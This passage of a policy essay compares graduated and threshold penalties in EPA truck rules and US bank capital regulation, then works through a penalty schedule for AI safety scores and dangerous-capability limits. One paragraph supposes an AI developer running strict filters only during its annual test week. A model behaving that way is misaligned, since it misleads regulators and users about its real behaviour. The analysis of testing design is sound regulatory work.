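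The D.C. Circuit also struck down the final rule, in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), because the agency had changed one of its conditions without warning. The old text allowed penalties only if substantial work "will be required" to meet the standard, and most of the industry had finished that work by 2012. The EPA had never before proposed these penalties after a standard took effect. By the time of the ruling, Navistar had announced that it would adopt its rivals' technology, and the agency conceded that striking down the rule would do no harm.

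Much of this trouble arose because the EPA wrote the schedule when one known company needed it, so every number in it looked like a favour or a punishment. A regulator could avoid most of this by publishing the standard, the penalty slope and the upper limit together before anyone took a test.

### The 2026 proposal

The EPA now wants to use the hybrid again. From model year 2027, the NOx limit for heavy trucks is due to fall from 200 to 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), a fact sheet from July, proposes to keep that limit but let makers that aren't ready pay to sell engines above it. Wolfe's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (2026) reports that only engines that meet the 2026 standards would qualify. An engine could emit almost six times the new limit, compared with two and a half times in 2012. Transport Topics'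 *EPA proposes cost-saving revision to 2027 truck emission rule* reports that each maker could also sell up to 5% of its production under the old requirements until 2029 without using credits.

This time the agency made its proposal before the standard took effect and invited comments, which answers the courts' main objections. The California Attorney General (2026) filed comments for a group of states and cities, objecting that the whole package, including shorter warranties, would increase pollution and that the EPA never evaluated the consequences. The EPA says the package keeps almost 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the original rule.

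Clark (2026) told truck operators in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that the final rule had still not appeared by mid-November. Manufacturers were weeks away from the new model year and did not know what an engine at 100 milligrams would cost them. The incentive to finish a cleaner engine depends on that figure, and that incentive has most of its effect while engineers are still designing.

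## Penalties and restrictions in bank capital rules

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is mainly what shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%, and it can lose $8 billion before its debts exceed what it owns.

Like a safety score, a bank's capital ratio is continuous, and higher is better. Regulators rarely fine a bank for a low ratio, because the fine would come out of the capital the bank is already short of. Instead, they restrict what the bank can do, and the restrictions tighten in steps as the ratio falls. Most of the rules below use a strict version of the ratio, common equity tier 1 (CET1), which counts little besides shareholders' money.

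### Closing a bank before its capital runs out

During the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress took away much of that discretion in 1991. Under its system of "prompt corrective action", every bank with insured deposits is placed in one of five capital categories, and the regulator has to act as the bank falls into lower ones.

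| Category | Total capital ratio | CET1 ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4.5% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4.5% | Must submit a recovery plan, can't pay dividends, faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator can force a share sale or merger and replace directors |
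| Critically undercapitalised | Equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Total capital includes some long-term debt that can absorb losses. The law uses other ratios too, and a bank's worst ratio decides its category.

US bank capital rules impose penalties in bands, the last of which is closure. Congress set the capital threshold for closure above zero so that regulators could close a bank while its assets still covered its deposits. The higher bands give the owners time and a reason to raise money first, and some evidence suggests that this works. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001), in *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, found that banks raised their capital ratios after FDICIA without taking more credit risk to compensate.

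The system did much worse in the 2008 crisis. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the banks that had failed since 2008 after going through these steps because of falling capital. Every one of them had cost the deposit insurance fund money, and their losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as those at failed banks that had never gone through the steps. A capital ratio falls only when a bank recognises its losses, and a bank with bad property loans may not do so until long after the borrowers get into trouble. Much of the money had therefore been lost by the time the ratio reached the lower bands.

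The upper bands also have cliffs, and a regulator helped one bank avoid falling off one. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender with about $30 billion in assets, relied heavily on deposits from brokers, which it could take freely only while it was "well capitalised". In May 2008 an official at its regulator kept it in that category for the previous quarter by letting it count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by 31 March. IndyMac failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating. Congress had told supervisors what to do at each ratio, but they could still be lenient about what a bank counted towards it.

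Silicon Valley Bank stayed in the top capital category until it failed. At the end of 2022, its CET1 ratio was about 15%, more than twice the 6.5% that category required. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion and asked for another $100 billion for the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Silicon Valley Bank's ratio was so high partly because an accounting rule lets banks keep a bond on their books at cost if they say they will hold it until it matures. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of the bank's bonds, and it had about $15 billion of losses on the bonds it kept at cost, compared with about $16 billion of equity. With those losses included, its ratio would have been close to zero. The bank also had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's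 own review, but none of them moved it out of its category.

American regulators have proposed to close part of this gap. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, describes a change that would make regional banks count unrealised gains and losses on bonds they might sell, but not on those they plan to hold to maturity, in their capital. The change would be phased in from January 2027. At Silicon Valley Bank, it would have counted about $2.5 billion of losses, but not the $15 billion on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity.

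Changing the bands would not have helped here, because the score was wrong. A regulator of AI services would have the same problem if the services' scores dated from January and someone published a reliable new attack in June. Penalties based on scores can change only after a new test, so the regulator also needs the power to act on other evidence.

### A buffer that banks would not use

After 2008, the Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors whose standards most large financial centres adopt, added a milder set of stepped restrictions above the minimum. A bank needs a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5%. It should also hold a *conservation buffer* of another 2.5 points, which it can run down in bad years. While its ratio is between 4.5% and 7%, the rules limit the share of its earnings it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

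| CET1 ratio | Most that the bank can pay out | For a bank earning $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | No limit | No limit |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 60% of earnings | $600 million |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 40% | $400 million |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 20% | $200 million |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | Nothing | $0 |

The first step looks mild, since a bank that normally pays out half of its earnings could let its ratio drop from 7.1% to 6.4% without breaking any limit. The schedule also helps a weak bank recover, because the earnings it can't pay out stay in the bank as capital. A fine of the same size would reduce the bank's capital and make recovery harder.

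The pandemic was the design's first large test. In March 2020, European and American supervisors publicly encouraged banks to use their buffers to keep lending, but banks mostly avoided doing so. *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (Couaillier et al., 2022) used the euro area's register of business loans to compare different banks' lending to similar borrowers. Banks with little room above their buffers cut lending relative to banks with more room, even after the researchers accounted for government guarantees and other support. Firms that depended on the constrained banks couldn't fully replace the loans, and they reduced their workforces.

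A Federal Reserve study, *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, 2021), found the same in the United States. Banks that had entered the pandemic close to their buffers cut loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter than other banks, and were 4% more likely to end a lending relationship.

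Banks therefore treated the top of a graduated zone as a minimum they had to stay above. The payout limits alone don't explain this well, because in 2020 supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic were restricting dividends whatever a bank's capital ratio. Investors' reactions probably mattered more. Some bank bonds stop paying interest when the limits bind, so a bank that enters its buffer alarms its bondholders as well as its shareholders. Banks also didn't know how quickly supervisors would expect them to rebuild the buffer.

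This evidence is limited because governments supported borrowers so heavily that bank losses stayed small, and few banks had to choose between using the buffer and failing their customers. A longer recession might have forced more banks to make that choice. Still, if banks avoid using a buffer even when regulators ask them to, it works for most purposes as a higher minimum capital requirement.

Regulators had more control where they could lower the requirement itself. The Bank of England cut a separate "countercyclical" buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, which gave banks more room without asking any of them to go below a required level. This difference matters for safety scores because a developer that receives only a small fine for scoring 89.9% may still lose many customers at once if the regulator also publishes a list of services that have "failed". A regulator that wants a graduated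 penalty should publish the score and its margin of error, and avoid a pass-or-fail label at 90%.

### Counting the days on which a risk estimate fails

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies need capital against sudden losses. Since the 1990s, the Basel rules have let a bank estimate that risk with its own model, if its supervisor approves. In the original version, the model produces a daily figure called *value at risk*, the loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1 day in 100. The required capital is roughly three times the recent average of that figure.

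A bank could hold less capital by reporting too low an estimate of its possible daily losses. To detect this, the rules require *backtesting*, which compares each day's estimate with the bank's actual gain or loss. Over 250 trading days, or roughly one year, losses should exceed an accurate model's estimates about 2.5 times. The penalty depends on how many times the bank's losses exceed its estimates.

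| Days over the estimate, out of 250 | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 33% |

Newer Basel rules calculate capital from a different risk measure and use a multiplier that ranges from 1.5 to 2, but the zones and percentage increases are almost the same.

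The Basel Committee did not choose the increases arbitrarily. Five bad days in 250 is 2%, so the bank's "1 in 100" estimate has behaved like a "1 in 50" estimate. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a loss that occurs 1 day in 100 is 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and one that occurs 1 day in 50 is 2.05 below it. The corrected multiplier is:

3 × (2.33 ÷ 2.05) ≈ 3.4

The same calculation for ten bad days, or 4% of days, gives almost exactly 4. The extra capital therefore brings the bank up to what it would have held if its estimate had been right. The penalty is graduated, in bands that match the apparent shortfall.

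The exception is the green zone, which is a tolerance margin. Four bad days would justify a multiplier of about 3.25, but the rule leaves it at 3. The penalty therefore jumps by 0.4 on the fifth bad day, then rises by only 0.1 or 0.15 for each further bad day.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The Basel Committee published the error rates behind its zones, which few regulators do. The table shows the chance that a bank falls in each zone, given how often its losses actually exceed its estimate. The last column gives the average extra capital across all possible results.

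| True share of days over the estimate | Green | Yellow | Red | Average extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 31.5% |

About one accurate model in nine gets a false alarm, while 44% of models that are wrong twice as often as they should be get no alarm at all. Starting the yellow zone at four days would cut those missed alarms to 26%, but it would raise false alarms to 24%. The test is weak because it looks for a rare event in a short record. (The table would apply just as well to an AI developer that promised at most 1% harmful answers, if a regulator checked 250 answers drawn at random from real use.)

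The three zones tie both the penalty and the burden of proof to the strength of the evidence against a bank's model. In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier, but the bank can argue that its model is sound and that an unusual market caused the bad days. An accurate model lands in the red zone only about once in 4,000 tests, so the supervisor presumes that a model there is faulty and requires the bank to fix it. China's test for AI services doesn't adjust the penalty or the burden of proof in this way.

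But the extra capital does not quite remove the gain from a low estimate. Under a normal distribution, a model that is wrong on 2% of days understates risk by about 12%. After the average increase in its multiplier, the bank still holds about 4% less capital than a bank with an accurate model. If the model is wrong on 5% of days, the bank holds about 9% less. The gain remains because errors in the green zone carry no penalty and the multiplier stops rising at 4. The supervisor's power to withdraw approval of the model should be a stronger deterrent.

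### Banks that overstate and understate their risk

Many banks have overestimated their risk. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang, 2008) studied the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. Accurate estimates would have produced about 74 days with losses larger than estimated, but there were only two. These banks were holding more capital than the rule intended, as theory predicts when a penalty jumps at its starting point and the measurement is noisy. Their models may also have underestimated how far gains in one market offset losses in another.

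Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that in the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its own estimates substantially more often. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

A fall in equity might coincide with volatile markets, which would make any model fail more often. Begley and co-authors therefore also used the jump in the Basel multiplier. How much capital a bank saves by reporting a low estimate depends on where its count of bad days stands relative to that jump, and banks under-reported more when doing so saved them more capital. They conclude that the reports were least informative when supervisors needed them most.

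AI developers could show the same pattern. A developer with plenty of money might aim well above a standard to be safe. One that is short of money and a few points below the standard has the strongest motive to inflate its score and the least to spend on real improvement. A regulator with a limited audit budget should probably spend more of it on developers in financial trouble.

A bank can also escape a limit by changing the model it uses to measure risk. In January 2012, a London trading unit of JPMorgan Chase was exceeding the bank's internal limit on value at risk. The bank switched the unit to a new model, which cut the estimate by about half and brought the unit back under the limit. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. A US Senate investigation found that the new model contained errors and that the bank had rushed it into use.

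The error rates in the table assume that one bad day doesn't make another more likely. That assumption failed in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile everywhere at once. Many banks had several bad days within weeks, and some reached the yellow or red zone. The penalty would have raised their capital requirements in the middle of a crisis. The EU changed its law that June to let supervisors ignore bad days that didn't reveal a fault in the model. Similarly, if a new attack worked on every AI model, many services would drop below the safety standard together. A regulator might then prefer to set a common deadline for fixing the problem rather than collect the largest fines in its schedule from the whole industry.

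### Surcharges on the largest American banks

The Federal Reserve requires extra capital from the eight American banks whose failure would do the most damage, which it calls global systemically important banks (GSIBs). Each has a score that rises with its size, complexity, cross-border business and ties to other financial firms. The *surcharge* on a bank's required capital ratio increases in steps as its score crosses trigger thresholds, so banks have good reason to stay below them. The Fed has therefore now proposed replacing the large steps with small ones.

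A bank calculates its score in two ways and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Under "method 2", which was written for the United States, the surcharge begins at 1% and rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score. The Fed chose such wide bands in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's business would not change its surcharge. But the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March, reports that scores "tend to cluster" near the upper limit of a band, especially at the end of the year.

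The proposal would divide each band into five, so the surcharge would rise by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score. The table shows both versions for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, where 0.1 percentage points equals $1 billion of capital.

| Method 2 score | Current surcharge | Capital | Proposed surcharge | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 2.5% | $25 billion | 2.3% | $23 billion |
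| 480 | 2.5% | $25 billion | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| 529 | 2.5% | $25 billion | 2.7% | $27 billion |
| 530 | 3.0% | $30 billion | 2.8% | $28 billion |

Crossing from 529 to 530 now requires the bank to hold $5 billion more capital, and under the proposal it would require $1 billion more. The bank's shareholders still own this money. But if funding from shares cost the bank five cents a year more per dollar than borrowing, the current jump would cost it $250 million a year and the new one $50 million.

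The new bands would leave the surcharge unchanged for a bank in the middle of an old band and raise it for a bank near the top. The banks that had worked hardest to stay just below a cutoff would lose that advantage. Other parts of the proposal more than offset these increases. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the average surcharge at 2.7% now and 2.3% under the whole package.

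That cut lowers the level of the requirement and is unrelated to the size of the steps. The Fed had already proposed similar small steps in 2023, in a package that banks liked much less, and it is now withdrawing that version. Supporters of stricter and looser capital rules can evidently agree that large jumps are a bad idea.

Some cliffs would remain because the proposal leaves the wide bands of "method 1" alone. Those bands match the Basel Committee's standard, and the Fed wants to stay consistent with other countries. Under method 1, the surcharge jumps from 2.5% to 3.5% at a score of 530, though this matters only for a bank whose method 1 surcharge is higher than its method 2 surcharge. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six American banks face higher domestic surcharges. The proposal would also keep the method 1 score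 of 130 at which a bank becomes a GSIB. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets faces no surcharge at a score of 129 but needs at least $5 billion of extra capital at 130.

### Scores that fall at the end of December

Most of the figures in a bank's score come from its accounts on 31 December, so a bank can lower its surcharge by shrinking some of its business for a few days at the end of the year and expanding it again in January. Accountants call this *window dressing*.

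The Federal Reserve Board cites several studies that found global systemically important banks (GSIBs) reducing their year-end activity to lower their capital surcharges. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, 2020) showed that GSIBs cut their private derivatives contracts at the end of the year by more than other banks did. Comparing them with other banks helps separate the effect of the surcharge from the holiday slowdown, since all banks tend to be less active then but only GSIBs save capital by it.

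*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Markus Behn and co-authors, 2022) found that systemically important banks in Europe reduced a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose business was easier to adjust. The paper warned that this window dressing can also change how banks rank against each other, so a bank that doesn't do it may look riskier than one that does.

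This form of shading affects other people immediately. The bank accurately reports its business on 31 December, but for a few days it lends and trades less than its customers want. The Federal Reserve Board notes that this can disrupt the supply of cash in some financial markets. An AI developer could do something similar by running strict filters during the week of its annual test and loosening them afterwards. The test result would be accurate for that week, but users would get worse service during it.

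Smaller steps alone would not reduce the average reward for window dressing. Suppose a bank can cut its score by 30 points each December. With 100-point bands, it has a 30% chance of being close enough to a line to drop a band, which lowers its capital requirement by 0.5 percentage points. With 20-point bands, it always drops at least one band, saving 0.1 points, and half of the time it drops two, saving 0.2. The average saving is 0.15 points in both cases, or $1.5 billion of capital for the bank with $1 trillion of assets. Smaller steps replace the very large reward for a bank just over a line with a modest reward for every bank.

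The proposal would therefore also have GSIBs report averages over the year instead of year-end figures. If a bank cut its derivatives by 20% for the last 10 of 250 business days, its year-end figure would fall by 20%, but its average would fall by only 0.8%.

The Fed would vary how often banks measure different items. Banks would average daily figures for derivatives, tradable securities, and money owed to and by other financial firms, because they can change these quickly. They would average monthly figures for items such as hard-to-value assets, because a bank can't easily sell these and buy them back a week later, and calculating them every day would be expensive. Banks that are not GSIBs would average only their four quarterly figures, since they have less to gain from a low score. But a bank just below the threshold of 130 has a great deal to gain, and it could prepare for four measurement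 days more easily than for 250.

### A score that drifted without any change in risk

The surcharge also shows how a fixed scale can become outdated. Method 1 compares each bank with a worldwide total, so a bank's score depends partly on what other banks do, as AILuminate's grades depend on its reference model. The Fed chose fixed weights for Method 2 so that a bank could predict its own score. But because those weights apply to dollar amounts, inflation and economic growth push scores up.

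From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 scores rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. The Fed attributes much of that difference to the weights rather than to greater risk. It proposes to divide most of the weights by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for U.S. economic growth. The weights would not rise again in a prolonged downturn, because higher surcharges could make the downturn worse.

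The Fed intended a bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from other firms to account for 20% of its score, but it had little data in 2015, and the actual share turned out to be about 30%. This part of the score was also a ratio of borrowing to risk-weighted assets, so a bank could lower its score by taking on riskier assets without borrowing less. The proposal would use the amount borrowed instead.

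An AI safety score could drift in a similar way, because a test from 2026 may become easier as models improve or harder as attackers learn. A regulator should state at the start how and when it will revise the scale, so that each revision doesn't become a negotiation over who gains.

### Small steps and volatile requirements

Bankers object that finer steps make capital requirements more volatile and so harder to plan for. A bank in the middle of a 100-point band can currently be fairly sure that its surcharge won't change next year, but it couldn't be with 20-point bands. Jones Day says changes in score will pass "more directly" into the surcharge.

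The objection is right that the surcharge would change more often under the proposal, but wrong about the size of the changes, which would be smaller. Suppose a bank's score rises by 10 points and the bank is equally likely to be anywhere within its band. Under the current rule, it has a 10% chance of needing $5 billion more. Under the proposal, it has a 50% chance of needing $1 billion more. The average increase is $500 million in both cases, but the typical swing (the square root of the average squared change) falls from about $1.6 billion to $0.7 billion.

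However, wide bands do give a more stable surcharge to banks that steer their scores. A bank that can hold its score at 525 every December keeps the same surcharge, though its risk may rise during the rest of the year. Part of the stability that banks would lose without wide bands comes from this steering. They would still get some warning, because an increase takes effect only after at least a full calendar year, while a decrease takes effect sooner. A bank can use that time to raise capital or lower its score.

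None of this was final in the first week of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the surcharge rule shortly, but she gave no date. Gayed reported five days later that the Board had scheduled its vote for 10 December.

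### Averaging two years of stress tests

Large American banks also face a requirement with no bands. Each year, the Fed simulates a severe recession and estimates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall. The result largely determines the bank's *stress capital buffer*, which replaces the fixed 2.5-point buffer. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* gives the total requirement as a 4.5% minimum plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% and, for the largest banks, a surcharge. If a bank's ratio falls below this total, limits on its payouts begin.

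Above the 2.5% floor, a bank with a slightly worse stress test result needs only slightly more capital. But any error in the simulation also changes the requirement, and the Fed uses a different hypothetical recession every year. Goldman Sachs had a stress capital buffer of 6.2% after the 2024 test and 3.4% after the 2025 test, which used a milder recession. The difference was roughly $20 billion of capital. The Fed had first set the 2024 buffer at 6.4% and lowered it after Goldman asked it to reconsider, which reduced the requirement by more than $1 billion.

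The Fed has chosen to smooth stress test results by averaging them over two years. It asked for comments on the change in April 2025 (Federal Reserve Board, *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, 2026). In February 2026 it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it overhauled the test (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). The Board adopted averaging on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Its aims included less volatile capital requirements and more openness about the test (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

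If the errors in two annual tests are unrelated, averaging the results reduces the typical error by about 30%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a typical error of one percentage point, the error in its capital requirement would fall from $10 billion to about $7 billion.

But averaging delays the response to real changes. If the same bank became riskier and its result rose from 3% to 5%, its buffer would be 4% in the first year, $10 billion less than the new result would require. If it became safer by the same amount, it would hold $10 billion too much for a year. Prompt corrective action serves as a backstop because it uses the latest capital ratio rather than an average, but it can also come very late, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank.

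## A penalty schedule for an AI safety score, worked through

The schedule below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It applies to a chat service that must give harmless answers to 90% of 1,000 random questions each year. If the measured score is *s*, the yearly penalty is:

- nothing when *s* is 88 or more
- €1 million × (88 − *s*) when *s* is between 80 and 88
- €8 million when *s* is below 80, plus suspension if a second test confirms the result

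The standard is still 90, so a service that scores 89 must publish a plan to improve, but it pays nothing. Below 88, each additional harmful answer lowers the score by a tenth of a point and adds €100,000 to the charge.

### Where each number comes from

The two-point margin is about two standard errors, since the standard error is 0.95 points for a service with a true score of 90. With this margin, such a service is charged only about 2% of the time. If the test had 4,000 questions, the standard error would halve and the charge could start at 89.

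The €1 million per point has to come from an estimate of harm. Suppose a service answers 10 billion prompts a year, 1% of them resemble the test questions, and a harmful answer causes €1 of harm on average. One missing point then means a million more harmful answers, or €1 million of harm. A service with a tenth as many prompts should pay €100,000 per point. Nobody knows these inputs well, but if a regulator publishes them, critics can correct specific numbers.

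The amount also depends on the chance of detection, so a regulator that tests only a quarter of services each year has to charge four times as much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how much this chance matters, using a firm under Indian data protection law. The firm complies when:

cost of complying < chance of a sanction × (fine + loss of reputation)

In its example, complying costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. With a 15% chance of a sanction, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, and the firm would comply if that chance were anything above 2.9%. The chapter concludes that an authority that can't detect breaches will fail even with large fines. The formula also suggests that a regulator could set a lower fine if a developer already loses customers when a low score is published.

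A government could pay private testers to detect more. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled AI companies that see how good their tester is before they decide how safe to be. In their model, a bounty for each unsafe system gives testers little reason to invest in better methods, because companies behave well in front of a good tester, so the tester finds nothing to report. Bova and colleagues recommend paying testers every time unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

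The suspension line marks the score below which fines stop deterring. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. If the smallest developer under the rule can pay €8 million, then:

suspension line = 88 − (€8 million ÷ €1 million per point) = 80

Below 80, losing another point would cost that developer nothing. If the regulator tested only a quarter of services and charged €4 million per point, the developer would run out of money at 86, and the suspension line would have to rise to that score. Testing rarely and charging more per point therefore saves money on testing but brings suspension much closer to the standard. A legal ceiling on fines has the same effect. Under California's limit of $1 million per violation, the charge would stop rising after about one point.

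### What services can expect to pay

The table compares the schedule with a €12 million threshold fine for any score below 90. Both columns of averages allow for random error.

| True score | Chance of paying under the schedule | Average charge | Average threshold fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | under 0.1% | about zero | €1.5m |
| 90% | 2% | under €0.01m | €5.7m |
| 89% | 14% | €0.1m | €10.0m |
| 88% | 48% | €0.4m | €11.7m |
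| 87% | 81% | €1.1m | €12.0m |
| 85% | over 99% | €3.0m | €12.0m |
| 82% | almost 100% | €6.0m | €12.0m |

As the true score falls from 91 to 89, the average threshold fine rises by €8.5 million and the average charge by less than €0.1 million. As it falls from 87 to 82, the threshold fine hardly changes, while the charge rises by almost €5 million.

The margin also weakens the incentive to reach 90. All three developers in the earlier example start at 80, and A can improve most cheaply. A would reach 90 if the charge started at 90, but under this schedule it stops at about 88.2 because further improvement would save it very little. B and C still choose 85 and 82. Safety spending and harm together come to €20 million, compared with €19 million without the margin and €23.6 million under the threshold fine.

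The margin thus costs about €1 million in this example, and its benefit is mostly fairness. Without it, a service with a true score of 90 would pay a penalty almost half the time, although the average bill would be only about €0.4 million. A regulator that wants both the margin and a true score of 90 from A can set the standard at 92 and start the charge at 90.

### Suspension and the second test

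A service with a true score of 79 scores below 80 on a single test only about 77% of the time, and one with a true score of 81 does so about 20% of the time. Suspending a service by mistake is much worse than overcharging it by €1 million, so the schedule requires a second test with new questions. The regulator suspends the service only if both scores are below 80.

| True score | Below 80 on the first test | Suspended, second test of 1,000 questions | Suspended, second test of 4,000 questions |
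|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 81% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 79% | 77% | 59% | 72% |
| 78% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| 77% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

A second test of the same length raises the share of services at 79 that the regulator misses from 23% to 41%. A longer second test reverses most of that increase and also makes wrongful suspensions rarer. Few services will need a second test, so the extra questions are manageable for the regulator. A service that escapes suspension still pays almost €8 million and faces the same test the next year.

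It is harder to show that suspension does more good than harm. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that a regulator that counts only a system's failures will always favour withdrawing it, because the count ignores what users lose. In one of its simulations, a system starts to fail 20% of the time, while the human alternative fails 1% of the time. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the burden of using the alternative for one task is less than 0.19 times the harm from one failure.

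The same comparison counts against suspending the whole chat service. If its users moved from this service, which scores 80, to a rival that scores 90, they would receive 10 million fewer harmful answers a year, which saves €10 million. But the suspension would interrupt 10 billion prompts. If losing the service cost users more than a tenth of a cent per prompt, the suspension would do more harm than it prevented. The regulator should therefore suspend only the failing part of the service, such as answers to medical questions, where it can. The main argument for a full suspension is that the threat of one deters developers that fines can't reach.

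A suspended service also needs a way to regain approval, but with unlimited attempts, a bad one would eventually pass. deVadoss simulated systems that applied for approval 24 times, with about 30% of the versions slightly too unsafe to approve. Applying the same test each time approved 94% of the acceptable versions, but it wrongly approved at least one bad version in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of error at each attempt cut that to 1%, but approved only 21% of the acceptable versions. A simpler rule would allow two attempts a year and combine their results.

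### A test of dangerous capability

The schedule works much worse for a score that measures how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and a higher score is worse. The danger level is 60, where a model could guide an amateur through the whole process. Expected harm starts at €1 million a year for a score of 40 and rises tenfold with every five points, while the developer can pay at most €2 billion.

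| Score | Expected harm per year | Most that a fine can take |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | €1 million | €1 million |
| 50 | €100 million | €100 million |
| 55 | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| 60 | €10 billion | €2 billion |
| 65 | €100 billion | €2 billion |

A fine equal to the expected harm stops rising at about 56.5, before the danger level, so it stays the same between 57 and 65 while the harm grows about fortyfold. Charging the developer only after a disaster would deter even less. If a model at 60 had a 1% chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage, the developer would expect to lose 1% of €2 billion, or €20 million a year, against €10 billion of expected harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it owns.

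A threshold penalty deters better than a graduated one when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer that would lose €2 billion for passing a fixed limit, and nothing otherwise, would spend up to €2 billion to stay below it. Shavell finds the same for negligence law, under which a careful firm owes nothing. As a firm's assets grow, it starts to take full care before they equal the harm it could do. With those same assets, it would take less care under a rule that made it pay for every accident.

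The tolerance margin also has to change direction. With 100 tasks, the standard error near the middle of the scale is about 5 points, enough to hide a tenfold difference in harm. A regulator that wants to stop models before 60 might build its limit like this:

60 − 10 (two standard errors) − 10 (weak testing) − 5 (improvements before the next test) = 35

The second deduction is about as large as the gain the AI Security Institute measured from better prompts and tools. The third allows for new tools and techniques that make a model more capable after release than it was in the test. A model above 35 could go on sale only with safeguards that outside testers had checked.

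Such a low limit stops some harmless models. A model with a true score of 30 would exceed it about 12% of the time. With 400 tasks, the allowance for random error would halve, the limit could rise to 40, and that model would almost never exceed it. For the chat service, the regulator confirms the result before suspending the service. Here it should stop the release before running the second test, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

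The evidence does not yet support even a curve linking score to harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success, minus the harm that would happen without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and they chose many of the other figures themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

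*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to estimating the harm per point of score. It describes nine models that link scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks to the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models playing experts estimated these links, so they are a reasonable basis for choosing a cautious limit but a poor one for calculating a penalty.

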